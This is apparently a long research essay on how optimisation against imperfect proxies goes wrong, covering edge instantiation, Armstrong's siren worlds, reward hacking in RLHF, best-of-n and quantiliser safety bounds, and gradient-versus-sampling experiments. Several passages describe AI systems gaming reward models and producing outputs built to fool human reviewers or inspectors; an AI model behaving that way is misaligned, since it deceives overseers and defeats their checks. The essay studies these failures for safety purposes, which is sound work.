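The article's example comes from a 2009 talk in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI system should maximise how much better it becomes at compressing its sensory data over time. He expected this to motivate science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied from the audience that the system would score higher by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The encrypted stream looks random and can't be compressed much until the key is revealed, when it shrinks to almost nothing. Each revelation therefore produces a huge gain in compression but teaches the system nothing about the world.

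An option is "unforeseen" here if the designer didn't think of it, whether it is rare or common in the base distribution. Arbital suggests that when people look for ways to produce smiles, they look for good ways, so the bad ones don't come to mind. Experience during development may not reveal the missing options, because a weaker system may have no access to π₀. Replacing the written goal with a learned one doesn't remove the problem, since a large learned function can also have its maximum somewhere nobody considered.

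In *Edge instantiation*, last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky expects that for most goals people might write down or teach, the maximum will sit at an extreme edge of what is possible. His example starts from a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, to have AI systems make people smile. If the system counts anything that looks like a smile, and has a fixed amount of matter, it gets the most smiles by making each one as small as it can, even though size was not part of the goal. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

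A maximum at the edge of the base distribution can be extremely rare without being fragile. Suppose a design has 20 independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the base distribution, and the proxy is their sum. The proxy peaks at 20, when every feature equals 1. Only one design in 10²⁰ has all its features above 0.9, so testing designs drawn from the base distribution will never reach that corner. Yet lowering every feature by 0.05 lowers the proxy only from 20 to 19. A retrained proxy with different weights has its maximum in the same corner if all the weights remain positive, so neither perturbing the design nor retraining the proxy would reveal a problem.

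Yudkowsky also expects simple patches to fail. In his example, an artificial agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because its goal gives more credit for more water. If the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. If the designer makes the goal all-or-nothing, satisfied by four buckets, the agent still keeps pouring to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. These thought experiments concern very capable agents and don't establish how often a patch fails for a system with fewer options. They do show that when a designer rules out one bad maximum, the option with the next-highest score becomes the new maximum, and it may closely resemble the one excluded.

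### A message to the reviewer

In the 2019 discussion *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*, a commenter replying to Garrabrant argued that human approval is dangerous to optimise because it has "unstable, surprising maxima". The commenter's example was a rocket design that spells out a message to the person reviewing it. The commenter expected working rockets to resemble many almost-working ones, and the message to be much more sensitive to small changes.

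In the reply, "surprising" meant that few starting points would lead a local search to the design, so its basin is small. The size of the basin doesn't determine how often the base distribution produces the design. A program that arranges tanks and nozzles will almost never write a legible sentence by accident, but a language model trained on millions of sales pitches could easily write one. The same message might therefore be rare under one base distribution and common under another.

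The claim of fragility is also open to doubt. People can read a sentence with several misspellings, whereas a real rocket may fail because of one bad seal. According to the reply, almost-working rockets might indeed be rarer than convincing messages, but the landscape would probably still favour local search. A message's effect does depend heavily on who evaluates it. A message written in English for an engineer has no effect on a colleague who reads only Japanese, or on a program that calculates thrust.

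The reply suggested that such maxima would matter less for a written specification. It gave little argument for this expectation, but other parts suggest why it might hold. If the search aims only at the specification, a bad design must also happen to look good to the engineer to be approved. The reply expressed hope that two imperfect proxies would agree mostly on good rockets, and gave a hypothetical case in which the top 0.01% of designs by specification fall mostly within the top 1% by approval. A formula for thrust and mass also gives no credit for a message, so the search doesn't favour designs that contain one.

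This is a reasonable case for preferring an independent review, but it does not make written specifications safe. Schmidhuber's compression goal and the goal of filling the cauldron are both written goals with terrible maxima. But a reviewer who took no part in the optimisation has a fair chance of recognising a flooded workshop as a failure.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made a related argument about whole futures in 2014. He imagined a superintelligent AI that is secretly malevolent but tightly controlled. It may only design possible future worlds, show them to human inspectors and supply a plan for reaching whichever world they approve. It must do all this honestly, so its only freedom is the choice of worlds to present. Armstrong argued that it would design a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but conceals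 terrible suffering. The inspectors can apply any checks they like, including follow-up questions and philosophical reflection, but those checks are far simpler than a world, which leaves plenty of room to hide things that no check will reach.

The argument does not depend on the malevolent designer. If such a world is possible, an exhaustive search for the world that best passes inspection could return it without anyone intending harm. Armstrong considered the reply that truly good worlds should outnumber sirens, because a siren needs both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it. He answered with a milder case, the marketing world, which hides no evil but devotes everything to making a good impression. People in a good world don't spend their days announcing how happy they are in case an inspector is watching, but puppets could, and their world would score better. Adding another check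 would not solve the problem, because the search would then also select for worlds that are good at passing that check.

His remedy was to search less hard. One version picks at random among worlds that people would judge acceptable, because siren and marketing worlds score highest but are heavily outnumbered. Another limits the options to the outcomes of 25 real yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million futures. Few of those should be marketing worlds, unless one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that itself optimises for passing inspection.

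In the comments Armstrong put numbers on the idea. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable, one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, and any siren in the sample outranks everything else. If p is the share of acceptable worlds and q the share of sirens, the chance that N random draws contain an acceptable world and no siren is close to

$$(1-e^{-pN})\,e^{-qN}$$

With N = 10¹⁰², the sample contains about 100 acceptable worlds on average and has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of containing a siren. With N = 10¹²¹, the sample almost certainly contains a siren, which will then be selected. A commenter suggested stopping at the first world that passes inspection, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. The chance of ending with a siren is then q/(p + q), or about 10⁻²⁰, a hundred times smaller than when choosing the best of 10¹⁰² worlds.

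All of this assumes that sirens are much rarer than acceptable worlds, but nobody has measured how common either is. If sirens were ten times as common as acceptable worlds, no sample size would give more than a 3.5% chance of ending with an acceptable one. A sceptical commenter also objected that, among worlds that pass inspection, true value might be unrelated to how well they pass. The top-ranked world would then be as good, on average, as a random one that passes, whereas Armstrong's argument requires it to be worse.

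The marketing argument offers some support, because effort spent on seeming good is no longer available for being good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the same competition for resources. The commenter proposed another helpful assumption, that random draws might favour plausible worlds, which people with ordinary human values would have helped bring about. Armstrong's 25 decisions do something similar, so their safety comes as much from a favourable base distribution as from the limited search.

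Armstrong's remedy, which requires a random choice among the acceptable options, is also in tension with Yudkowsky's cauldron example. *Edge instantiation* points out that flooding the workshop also counts as an acceptable way to fill a cauldron, so a lenient final test will not exclude it. Any earlier step that ranks candidates strongly, even for an unrelated reason such as saving disk space, can pass the extreme options to that test.

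### Exploits that every search will find

Many documented exploits, such as excessive length and flattery, are neither rare nor fragile. Eisenstein and colleagues found several of these when they trained language models by reinforcement learning against an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores they combined. They hoped that if one reward model scored an answer too highly, the others would not. The ensemble helped on average, but some exploits received high scores from every model in it.

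After training against the ensemble, assistants trained for helpfulness gave about half their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. Models trained to write factually consistent news summaries made them shorter and left out figures, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully near their training data, but may all extrapolate in the same mistaken way far from it.

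So a search can exploit a proxy without finding unusual outputs. Best-of-n will favour lists as soon as a few of the n answers contain one, and a gradient or an evolving population can move towards them in small steps. But common and rare exploits aren't sharply separated. Slightly long summaries are common in the base distribution, while summaries as long as those the trained models wrote may be rare. In such cases, ordinary samples show which way the proxy errs, but not how far a search will go.

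| Exploit | Rare in ordinary draws? | Fragile when reworded or redrawn? | Fragile when the proxy is retrained? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long or list-shaped answers | No | No | No | A modest loss across most outputs |
| Quirk of one reward model | Often | Often | Yes | Poor outputs that pass automatic scoring |
| Extreme edge of a written goal | Yes | Not necessarily | Not if the goal stays the same | Severe harm after a gain in capability |
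| Message or siren that fools the reviewer | Depends on the base distribution | Uncertain | No | Severe harm that passes the final review |

Changing the search method offers little protection against common exploits, so the developer has to correct the proxy, using examples that are easy to find. If 8% of answers are lists, a sample of 50 will contain at least one list 98% of the time, and comparing the scores of lists with those of other answers may reveal the bias. The total damage can still be large because the exploit affects so many outputs.

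The choice of method could matter most for rare exploits, since a search that seldom leaves the base distribution is unlikely to find them. The documented cases probably understate the number of rare exploits, because people notice exploits that appear often and fail visibly, whereas a message that had persuaded its reviewer would have been recorded as a success.

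## How often does undirected sampling reach a bad maximum?

Best-of-n can return only an option it has drawn, and the proxy has no influence on the draws. Suppose that a fraction p of the base distribution consists of exploits that outscore everything else. A single draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore

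$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

These exploits have the top scores, so the search returns one whenever the sample contains any. P is therefore also the chance that the search returns an exploit.

| Share of exploits in the base distribution | n = 16 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0000016% | 0.0001% | 0.006% |

The last column matches the largest run by Gao and colleagues, who compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. As long as np is well below 1, the chance of drawing the exploit at least once is close to np, so doubling the sample roughly doubles the risk. The chance reaches one half at about 0.7/p draws, or 700,000 for a one-in-a-million exploit.

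These chances apply to each search, so a service that runs best-of-1,000 on a million prompts should expect about 1,000 one-in-a-million exploits, compared with one if it returned one random draw per prompt. Here p is the combined probability of all such exploits, so a thousand separate quirks with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each pose the same total risk as one quirk with a probability of 10⁻⁶.

An exploit that some honest options outscore behaves differently. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns an option y, assuming no two options have the same score:

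$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Suppose one sample in a million is a particular exploit, and one in 1,000 is an honest option that scores higher. If we draw n samples and keep the highest-scoring one, the chance of selecting the exploit peaks at about 0.04% near n = 1,000. By n = 10,000 it is below one in two million, because the samples almost always include a better-scoring honest option. Beyond the peak, drawing more samples makes this exploit less likely to be selected, but it makes exploits with the very highest scores more likely to be selected.

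Nobody knows in advance the probability p that a single draw is an exploit, but if m ordinary draws contain none, p is probably below 3/m. Best-of-n then probably returns an exploit in fewer than 3n/m of its searches. Showing this way that the rate for best-of-1,000 is below 1% would require checking 300,000 draws and finding no exploits. It is much less work to run the whole search 300 times and inspect only the 300 winners, which supports the same conclusion if none of them is an exploit.

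### The KL bound, and a stronger one

The usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence is not exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper limit:

$$D_{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Their counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Even if the search always returns the better output, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000. The formula is accurate when the sample is unlikely to contain repeats, which is usually true of long answers from a language model but often not of one-word answers. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

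The bound limits how far the search moves overall, and that distance grows slowly: 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* treats the divergence as a measure of how much optimisation a search has done. It is a poor measure of how much harm the search can do. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a single-author preprint that offers a framework and no new experiments on language models, spells out what a limit on divergence buys. If the proxy error always lies within an interval of width M, a search with divergence D can shift the average error by at most

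$$M\sqrt{D/2}$$

For best-of-2, this limit is 0.31M. From n = 20 onwards, it exceeds M and is uninformative, because the average error can never shift by more than M.

A more useful guarantee, with a simpler proof, is that the expected harm from best-of-n is at most n times that of a single random draw. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the harm that option x would do. Best-of-n returns one of the n options it drew, so that option's harm is at most the total harm of all n, and the expected total is n times the expected harm of one draw. This holds for every kind of harm and every proxy.

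The KL bound alone gives a weaker guarantee. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, best-of-1,000 returns it in 0.1% of searches. Another search with the same KL divergence, 5.9 nats, could return it 48% of the time by moving nearly half of its probability onto that exploit and keeping the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. So two methods compared at equal KL divergence can differ almost five-hundredfold in how often they return a particular exploit.

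The benefit of a larger n also levels off while the risk keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues show that the proxy ranks a best-of-n answer above a random one at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises that limit from 94% to 99.9% and multiplies the chance of selecting a rare top-scoring exploit by about 60. They conclude that n below 1,000 gives a very good trade-off between win rate and divergence. OpenAI found that even best-of-4 significantly increased how often people preferred the model's answers.

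### A flaw on rare outputs and a flaw on common ones

Wahi works through a model with five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random draw has an average true value of 0.31. Proxy A scores the three common outputs nearly correctly but badly overrates the two rare ones. As n increases, best-of-n under proxy A at first selects output a less often and output c more often, and the average true value peaks at 0.68 when n = 8. At n = 87 the average has fallen below 0.31. At that point, 97% of sets of 87 draws contain at least one of the two overrated outputs, and 35% contain e. As n grows further, best-of-n selects e almost every time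 and the average approaches 0.10.

Proxy B scores every output accurately except the most common one, which is worthless but gets the highest score. Choosing the highest-scoring of n samples is never better than a random draw. It already lowers the average true value at n = 2, to 0.18, and at n = 8 the average is 0.003.

The two flaws differ just as much in how easy they are to detect. On ordinary draws, proxy A is off by 0.05 on average and proxy B by 0.46. Anyone who checked a dozen outputs against proxy B would notice its flaw, but a casual check would usually miss proxy A's.

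The example also shows that KL divergence is a poor measure of harm. The search is 1.1 nats from the base distribution at its best point under proxy A. Under proxy B it can never move more than 0.69 nats, and at that limit the true value is zero.

### How the true value changes with n

To describe the possible curves in general, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each proxy score with its percentile u in the base distribution, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n then picks an output at percentile u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1 as n increases. If r(u) is the average true value of outputs at that percentile, the result of the search is

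$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

They describe four regimes, in which the true value improves throughout, rises and then falls (reward hacking), falls and then rises (which they call reward grokking), or declines from the start. They claim that f has at most one turning point for any bounded true value, and that the slopes of r at the bottom and top of the ranking determine the regime. Reward hacking, for instance, occurs only if the true value rises with the score among the worst-scoring outputs and falls with it among the best-scoring ones.

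The claim is too strong. Suppose the only right answers are those ranked between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles and those in the top 0.001%. The chance that best-of-n returns a right answer is then 10% at n = 1, 95% at n = 50, 9.5% at n = 10,000 and nearly 100% at n = 1,000,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The claim holds if r changes direction at most once along the ranking.

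Even then, the slope at the bottom of the ranking doesn't determine whether selection helps or harms at first. Under Wahi's proxy B, the true value rises through the lower half of the ranking and then drops to zero, yet selection does harm immediately because half of all draws are already in the bad upper half. The four regimes are still useful terms, but a team can't assume that a curve that has started to fall will keep falling.

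To choose n, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true values, converts the scores to percentiles, and solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The left side has the same sign as the slope of f. A small increase in n gives more weight to outputs above the e^(−1/n) quantile, which is the 88th percentile for n = 8 and the 99th for n = 100, and less weight to those below. At the solution, the effects of these two changes on f cancel.

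HedgeTune is difficult to apply because it needs true values. Khalaf and colleagues present this as a one-time calibration, and suggest that a stronger but more expensive reward model, or a language model acting as judge, could supply them. The calibrated n is then only as reliable as that evaluator. Calibration also can't account for an exploit that is missing from its data. A set of 12,600 answers to one prompt, the size they used in one experiment, has only about a 1% chance of including an exploit that occurs once in a million answers.

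In that experiment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote the answers, and a large public reward model stood in for the true value. The team trained much smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some of the small models, the large model's score rose and then fell as n increased, and tuning n recovered the peak. Other small models gave scores that conflicted with the large model's at every n, so the best setting was no selection. Because the stand-in is itself a reward model, the results only cover errors in predicting its preferences.

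### Softened best-of-n

Softened best-of-n draws n options as before but doesn't always keep the winner. It picks option i with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda U(x_j)}}$$

At λ = 0, the method picks an option from the sample uniformly at random. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

With softening, an exploit can appear in the sample without being selected. If one exploit scores a point higher than 99 other candidates with equal scores, it is selected 2.7% of the time at λ = 1 and 60% of the time at λ = 5. With a ten-point lead, it is selected more than 99% of the time even at λ = 1, so softening on raw scores protects least against the very large errors that heavy tails produce.

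Khalaf and colleagues avoid this weakness by using percentiles, so no lead can exceed 1. At λ = 5, the search selects a top-ranked exploit at about five times its base rate, however many samples it draws. It would select a one-in-a-million exploit in about five searches per million, compared with 5.8% of searches for best-of-60,000, but its average chosen output is only at the 81st percentile of the proxy.

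*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) explains why softening should help most when the proxy is poor. It derives limits on how far the chosen output can fall short of the best available. These limits depend on an average of the squared proxy error that gives more weight to large errors as λ increases. At λ = 0 it is the ordinary mean squared error on base draws, and as λ increases towards full best-of-n it approaches the largest squared error anywhere. The limits are worst-case, so a lower one for the softened method doesn't prove that it does better on a given task. In the paper's experiments, though, softening did reduce overoptimisation, especially when the proxy was of low quality.

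Khalaf and colleagues tested softening on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a proxy they had corrupted by reversing the relation between score and true value among the top scorers. Even with only the top 5% corrupted, softened selection with the best λ gave a true value about 10% higher than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples averaging μ + 1 and keeps the highest scorer. If scores are uniformly distributed, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for its average score. But it still multiplies the chance of selecting a very rare top-ranked exploit by μ + 1, just as best-of-n multiplies it by n.

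### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a search method with the limit on harm built in. A q-quantiliser ranks the options in a base distribution by the proxy and returns a random one from the top fraction q. This is similar to Armstrong's suggestion for avoiding siren worlds, which is to choose randomly among acceptable futures. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), the base distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The proxy then steers the system towards useful actions, and the base distribution keeps it away from bizarre ones.

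The guarantee is that expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm of a random draw. Let T be the top fraction q, and let c(x) ≥ 0 be the harm done by option x. Inside T, the quantiliser scales up every base probability by 1/q, and outside T it assigns zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
E_q[c] &= \sum_{x\in T}\frac{\pi_0(x)}{q}\,c(x)\\
&\le \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x}\pi_0(x)\,c(x)=\frac{E_{\pi_0}[c]}{q}
\end{aligned}$$

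The second line adds back the options outside T, which cannot decrease the sum because no harm is negative. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy's accuracy or require anyone to know what the harm is.

Suppose q = 0.01 and one default rocket design in a million would destroy the launch pad, costing £500 million. A random default design has an expected damage of £500. The quantiliser's design has at most a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the pad, so its expected damage is at most £50,000, even if the destructive designs score highest on the proxy.

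Best-of-100 satisfies the same limit, since its factor is n = 100, but the quantiliser's average score is slightly higher. With normally distributed scores, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while best-of-100 averages 2.51. MIRI reports more generally that quantilisation is optimal among all strategies that keep the expected cost within the factor 1/q. In practice, the two methods differ when the company draws more samples. If it draws 60,000 designs and picks one at random from the top 600, it still selects a one-in-a-million exploit about 0.01% of the time. Picking the single best design from the same pool raises that to 5.8%.

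The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one default design in 100 destroys the pad, a limit of 100 times the base rate allows the quantiliser to destroy it every time. The limit is useful only if the disaster is much rarer than q, and few base distributions have a measured disaster rate. MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Suppose the harms and benefits of a random action both average 100 and roughly cancel. A 0.01-quantiliser could raise the expected harm to 10,000, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a matching increase in the benefit.

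Repeated choices weaken the limit when the harm depends on how they combine. Suppose a design involves three separate decisions and fails catastrophically only if all three fall in the top 1% by proxy score. Random decisions would cause this failure in one design in a million. Three 0.01-quantilisers, each making one decision, would cause it every time. A single 0.01-quantiliser applied to whole designs would keep the chance at or below one in 10,000. The factor of 1/q survives repetition if the harms of separate choices add, but the parts of a rocket, for example, are rarely that independent. The same problem rules out quantilising a language model's answer word by word, because at q = 0.5 some thousand-word answers could become 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely.

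A drawback of ranking whole designs is that the factor that limits bad options also limits good ones. If a working rocket turns up once in a billion default designs, a 0.01-quantiliser returns one at most once in ten million tries. Best-of-n would need around a billion draws to have a good chance of finding one, and would then probably also find any equally rare exploit. It would return whichever of the two had the higher proxy score.

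## At the same proxy score, is gradient search worse than sampling?

Best-of-n chooses among designs without altering them. The choice depends only on the scores, so a winner that scores 8 is a random draw from the ordinary designs that score 8, and is as likely as any of them to be an exploit. The same holds for quantilisers and softened selection. Local search changes designs to raise their scores, so a design that started at 3 and climbed to 8 may have a higher or lower true value than one that scored 8 from the start.

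### Basins and summits

The chance that undirected sampling finds a given peak in the proxy score is the probability that the base distribution produces a design at the top of that peak. Gradient ascent only needs a starting design somewhere in the peak's basin, the set of designs from which following the gradient leads to the top, so its chance of finding the peak is the base distribution's probability of landing anywhere in that basin.

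Suppose a design passes if it scores at least 8, and only two peaks reach that score, one of good rockets and the other of exploits. A peak's summit is the part that scores at least 8. The table gives the share of the base distribution on each summit and in each basin for three possible landscapes.

| Landscape | Good rockets: summit, basin | Exploits: summit, basin | Exploits among passing samples | Exploits among successful climbs |
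|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit is a spike with a broad base | 10⁻³, 0.1 | 10⁻⁶, 0.1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Exploit has a small basin | 10⁻⁶, 0.1 | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ | 91% | 0.1% |
| Both peaks have the same shape | 10⁻³, 0.1 | 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At equal scores, gradient ascent is worse than sampling if the ratio of basin size to summit size is larger for the exploits than for the good rockets. Making a peak narrower doesn't by itself change this ratio. If both peaks are cones of height 10, the part above 8 is a fifth as wide as the base in every direction. With ten features, the basin is then 5¹⁰, or about ten million, times the size of the summit, whether the cone is wide or narrow.

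Two of the answers Garrabrant received in 2019 assumed different landscapes. John Maxwell considered an error with many narrow peaks that have broad bases (first row of the table). Gradient search would often climb these peaks and random sampling would rarely hit them, so false successes could outnumber real ones only with gradient search.

The commenter who suggested the rocket design with a message in it expected gradient search to be the safer method for human approval. The commenter compared it to water running downhill in the United States. Water from a random starting point is much more likely to end at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because the Mississippi drains so much more land. Random sampling is as likely to hit a patch of Death Valley as a patch of the same size at the river's mouth. Working rockets should resemble the mouth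 of the Mississippi, because many almost-working designs lead to them, and the design with the message should resemble Death Valley.

The message's fragility shrinks both its summit and its basin, so it lowers the risk under both methods and doesn't by itself favour gradient search. The claim about almost-working rockets does favour gradient search, because a good peak with long, gentle flanks has a large basin for the size of its summit.

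Another participant doubted that there was a general answer. One can construct a problem in which most options are safe but following the gradient from them leads to unsafe ones. There are also constructed cases where the search method hardly matters, such as a robot whose only possible accident is knocking over a vase in its way. If breaking the vase raises the score, any search that reaches a high enough score will find behaviour that breaks it.

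### When the slope follows the value

Gradient ascent never looks at a whole basin. It follows the slope where it stands, and since U = V + W, that slope has two parts:

$$\frac{dU}{dx}=\frac{dV}{dx}+\frac{dW}{dx}$$

Where the true value is steeper than the error, the search mostly follows the value. Where the error is steeper, it mostly follows the error. With many features, the share of each small gain in the proxy that is a gain in true value is

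$$s=\frac{\nabla V\cdot\nabla U}{|\nabla U|^2}=\frac{|\nabla V|^2}{|\nabla V|^2+|\nabla W|^2}$$

The second equality holds if the two slopes are at right angles, which should be roughly true when there are many features and the error is unrelated to the value. For sampling with normal errors, the corresponding share, v, is the ratio of variances in the regressional formula.

If both shares stay constant and gradient ascent has raised a design's score by d points, the design's expected true value differs from that of a sampled design with the same final score by (s − v)d. Which method gives the higher expected true value at equal scores therefore depends on whether the error is steeper, relative to the value, than we would expect from its size.

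An error can be small but steep. Suppose a design has a single feature x, a true value of sin x, and an error of 0.1 sin 100x. The error is a ripple a tenth as high as the true value but ten times as steep. The true value accounts for 99% of the proxy's variance, while the error accounts for 99% of its mean squared slope. Gradient ascent from a random start climbs to the crest of the nearest ripple, at most about 0.03 away, and stops there. Its final score includes the full 0.1 of error, whereas the error in sampled designs with the same score averages close to zero. Gradient ascent therefore does worse by about 0.1 at equal scores. If the ripple were the true value and sin x were the error, gradient ascent would do better by the same amount.

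The loss in this example can't exceed the height of the ripple. A single climb is also a weak search here, because it barely moves. The best of 100 random designs would almost always have a true value close to the maximum of 1.

Maxwell added, in favour of gradient search, that if the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated, the slope of U still correlates with the slope of V, however steep the error is. Climbing U therefore raises the true value on average. For example, if the true value slopes steadily in one direction and the search starts between two spikes of error, it will tend towards the spike where the true value is higher. He therefore expected the best few results of gradient search to be better than the best few of random sampling, even if gradient search did worse at a given proxy score.

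The argument fails if the proxy's error increases as the true value decreases. Where the error also changes faster than the true value, gradient search lowers the true value as it raises the score. For example, if a specification omits a heat shield, each gram removed from the shield raises the score and lowers the true value.

A search may also fail only after a long period of steady progress, so a short test can miss the problem. In *Tessellating Hills*, a toy model of gradient descent with a little random noise, one coordinate represents the intended direction of progress and 16 others add small local bumps to the landscape. For about 2,500 steps, the first coordinate improves steadily while the others wander. Then the combined slope of some of the bumps starts to push the search towards points where that slope is steeper. This slope soon dominates, and the search gets stuck in a local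 valley.

### Equal scores or equal effort

Some of the disagreement in 2019 arose because people were making two different comparisons. Garrabrant asked about two designs with the same proxy score, one found by sampling and the other by gradient search. A company with a fixed amount of computing power would instead want to compare what each method produces with that amount. In that comparison, gradient search usually reaches a much higher proxy score.

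*Everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization* points out that in n dimensions, a step in a random direction makes only about 1/√n as much progress as a well-aimed step of the same length. With 10,000 features and a proxy that slopes evenly in one direction, a random step changes the score on average by about 0.8% as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half of random steps lower it. Trying random steps and keeping only the improvements therefore takes about 250 tries to gain as much as one gradient step.

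Drawing whole designs at random is far less efficient than taking gradient steps. Suppose each of the 10,000 features is standard normal in the base distribution, so the score along the slope is too. Ten gradient steps of length 1 raise the score by 10 while changing the design by only a tenth of its typical length. Random sampling would need about 10²³ draws to find a score of 10, so the ten steps provide about 77 bits of optimisation. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, which discusses Garrabrant's sampling model of optimisation, also describes gradient descent as almost always far more efficient than generating and examining random points.

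One commenter shared Garrabrant's hunch that local search is more dangerous, but attributed the danger to this difference in power. Sampling would end with a plan that people barely approve of, and local search with one that they approve of very strongly. The commenter inferred from the success of image classifiers with millions of parameters that gradient descent can apply somewhere between thousands and trillions of bits of optimisation. If both methods ended with a barely approved plan, the commenter would worry about them equally.

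This probably explains much of the practical danger. Whether a higher score is harmful then depends on the proxy error, as it does for best-of-n. With light-tailed, independent errors, a higher score would be beneficial. But the ripple example shows that the search method can matter even when the scores are equal.

Garrabrant's comparison is also hard to carry out because gradient search can reach much higher proxy scores than sampling. The best of a million draws from a standard normal distribution scores about 4.9, so there are no sampled designs to compare with a gradient-optimised one that scores 10. An experiment can compare the two methods only at scores that both reach, where gradient search has optimised the proxy least.

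### The 2019 protocol and a first test

Garrabrant proposed a general form for such an experiment:

1. Create a true value function V, for example by writing down a formula or training a small network on random data.
2. Create a proxy U, either by adding an error to V or by training a second network to imitate it.
3. Choose a distribution μ from which to sample points.
4. Define a second distribution, μ̂, by sampling from μ and then improving each point by local search on U.
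5. Take only points whose proxy scores fall within a narrow high band, and compare the average V of those from μ with the average V of those from μ̂.

He expected the answer to depend heavily on the choices made at each step, and hoped to learn which choices mattered and why.

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen wrote a version at a workshop that Garrabrant also attended. Their true value function was a neural network with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden layers of ten neurons each, which used the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve. They first trained it for 5,000 steps on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth and alike that a proxy learned them very easily.

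The proxy had the same architecture. They trained it for 1,000 steps on the true values of 50 random points. Then they sampled a million points, recorded their proxy scores and true values, and ran 50 steps of gradient ascent on the proxy from each point. They sorted the random and optimised points into narrow bands by proxy score. Within each band, they subtracted the average true value of the random points from that of the optimised points. They averaged the results over ten repetitions.

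Across the bands, gradient ascent fairly consistently produced worse points than sampling did at the same proxy score, as Garrabrant had suspected.

In a second run, they trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values. The result reversed, and the optimised points were now better than random points with the same score.

Sorting into bands did not distort the comparison much, because the average proxy scores of the two groups within a band differed by no more than 0.01. As a further check, they replaced gradient ascent with best-of-100, and the difference at the same proxy score disappeared, as it should for a method that only filters.

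The formula with s and v suggests why the training method mattered so much. Fitting the proxy to values at 50 points does little to control its slope between them, because a network with 341 adjustable numbers can fit those values about equally well with many different functions. Fitting slopes directly makes the error flatter, so more of each gain during the climb is real. Sampling doesn't benefit in this way, because choosing a random point for its high score still partly selects for high error.

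The second proxy also had more information about the true function. The first learned from the function's values at 50 points, which gave it 50 numbers. The second learned from the slopes at 50 points, which gave it 500 numbers because each slope in ten dimensions has ten components. Some of the reversal could be due to this additional information. Hubinger also mentions no boundary keeping the search between 0 and 1. If points could leave that range, they would have reached regions where neither network had any training data.

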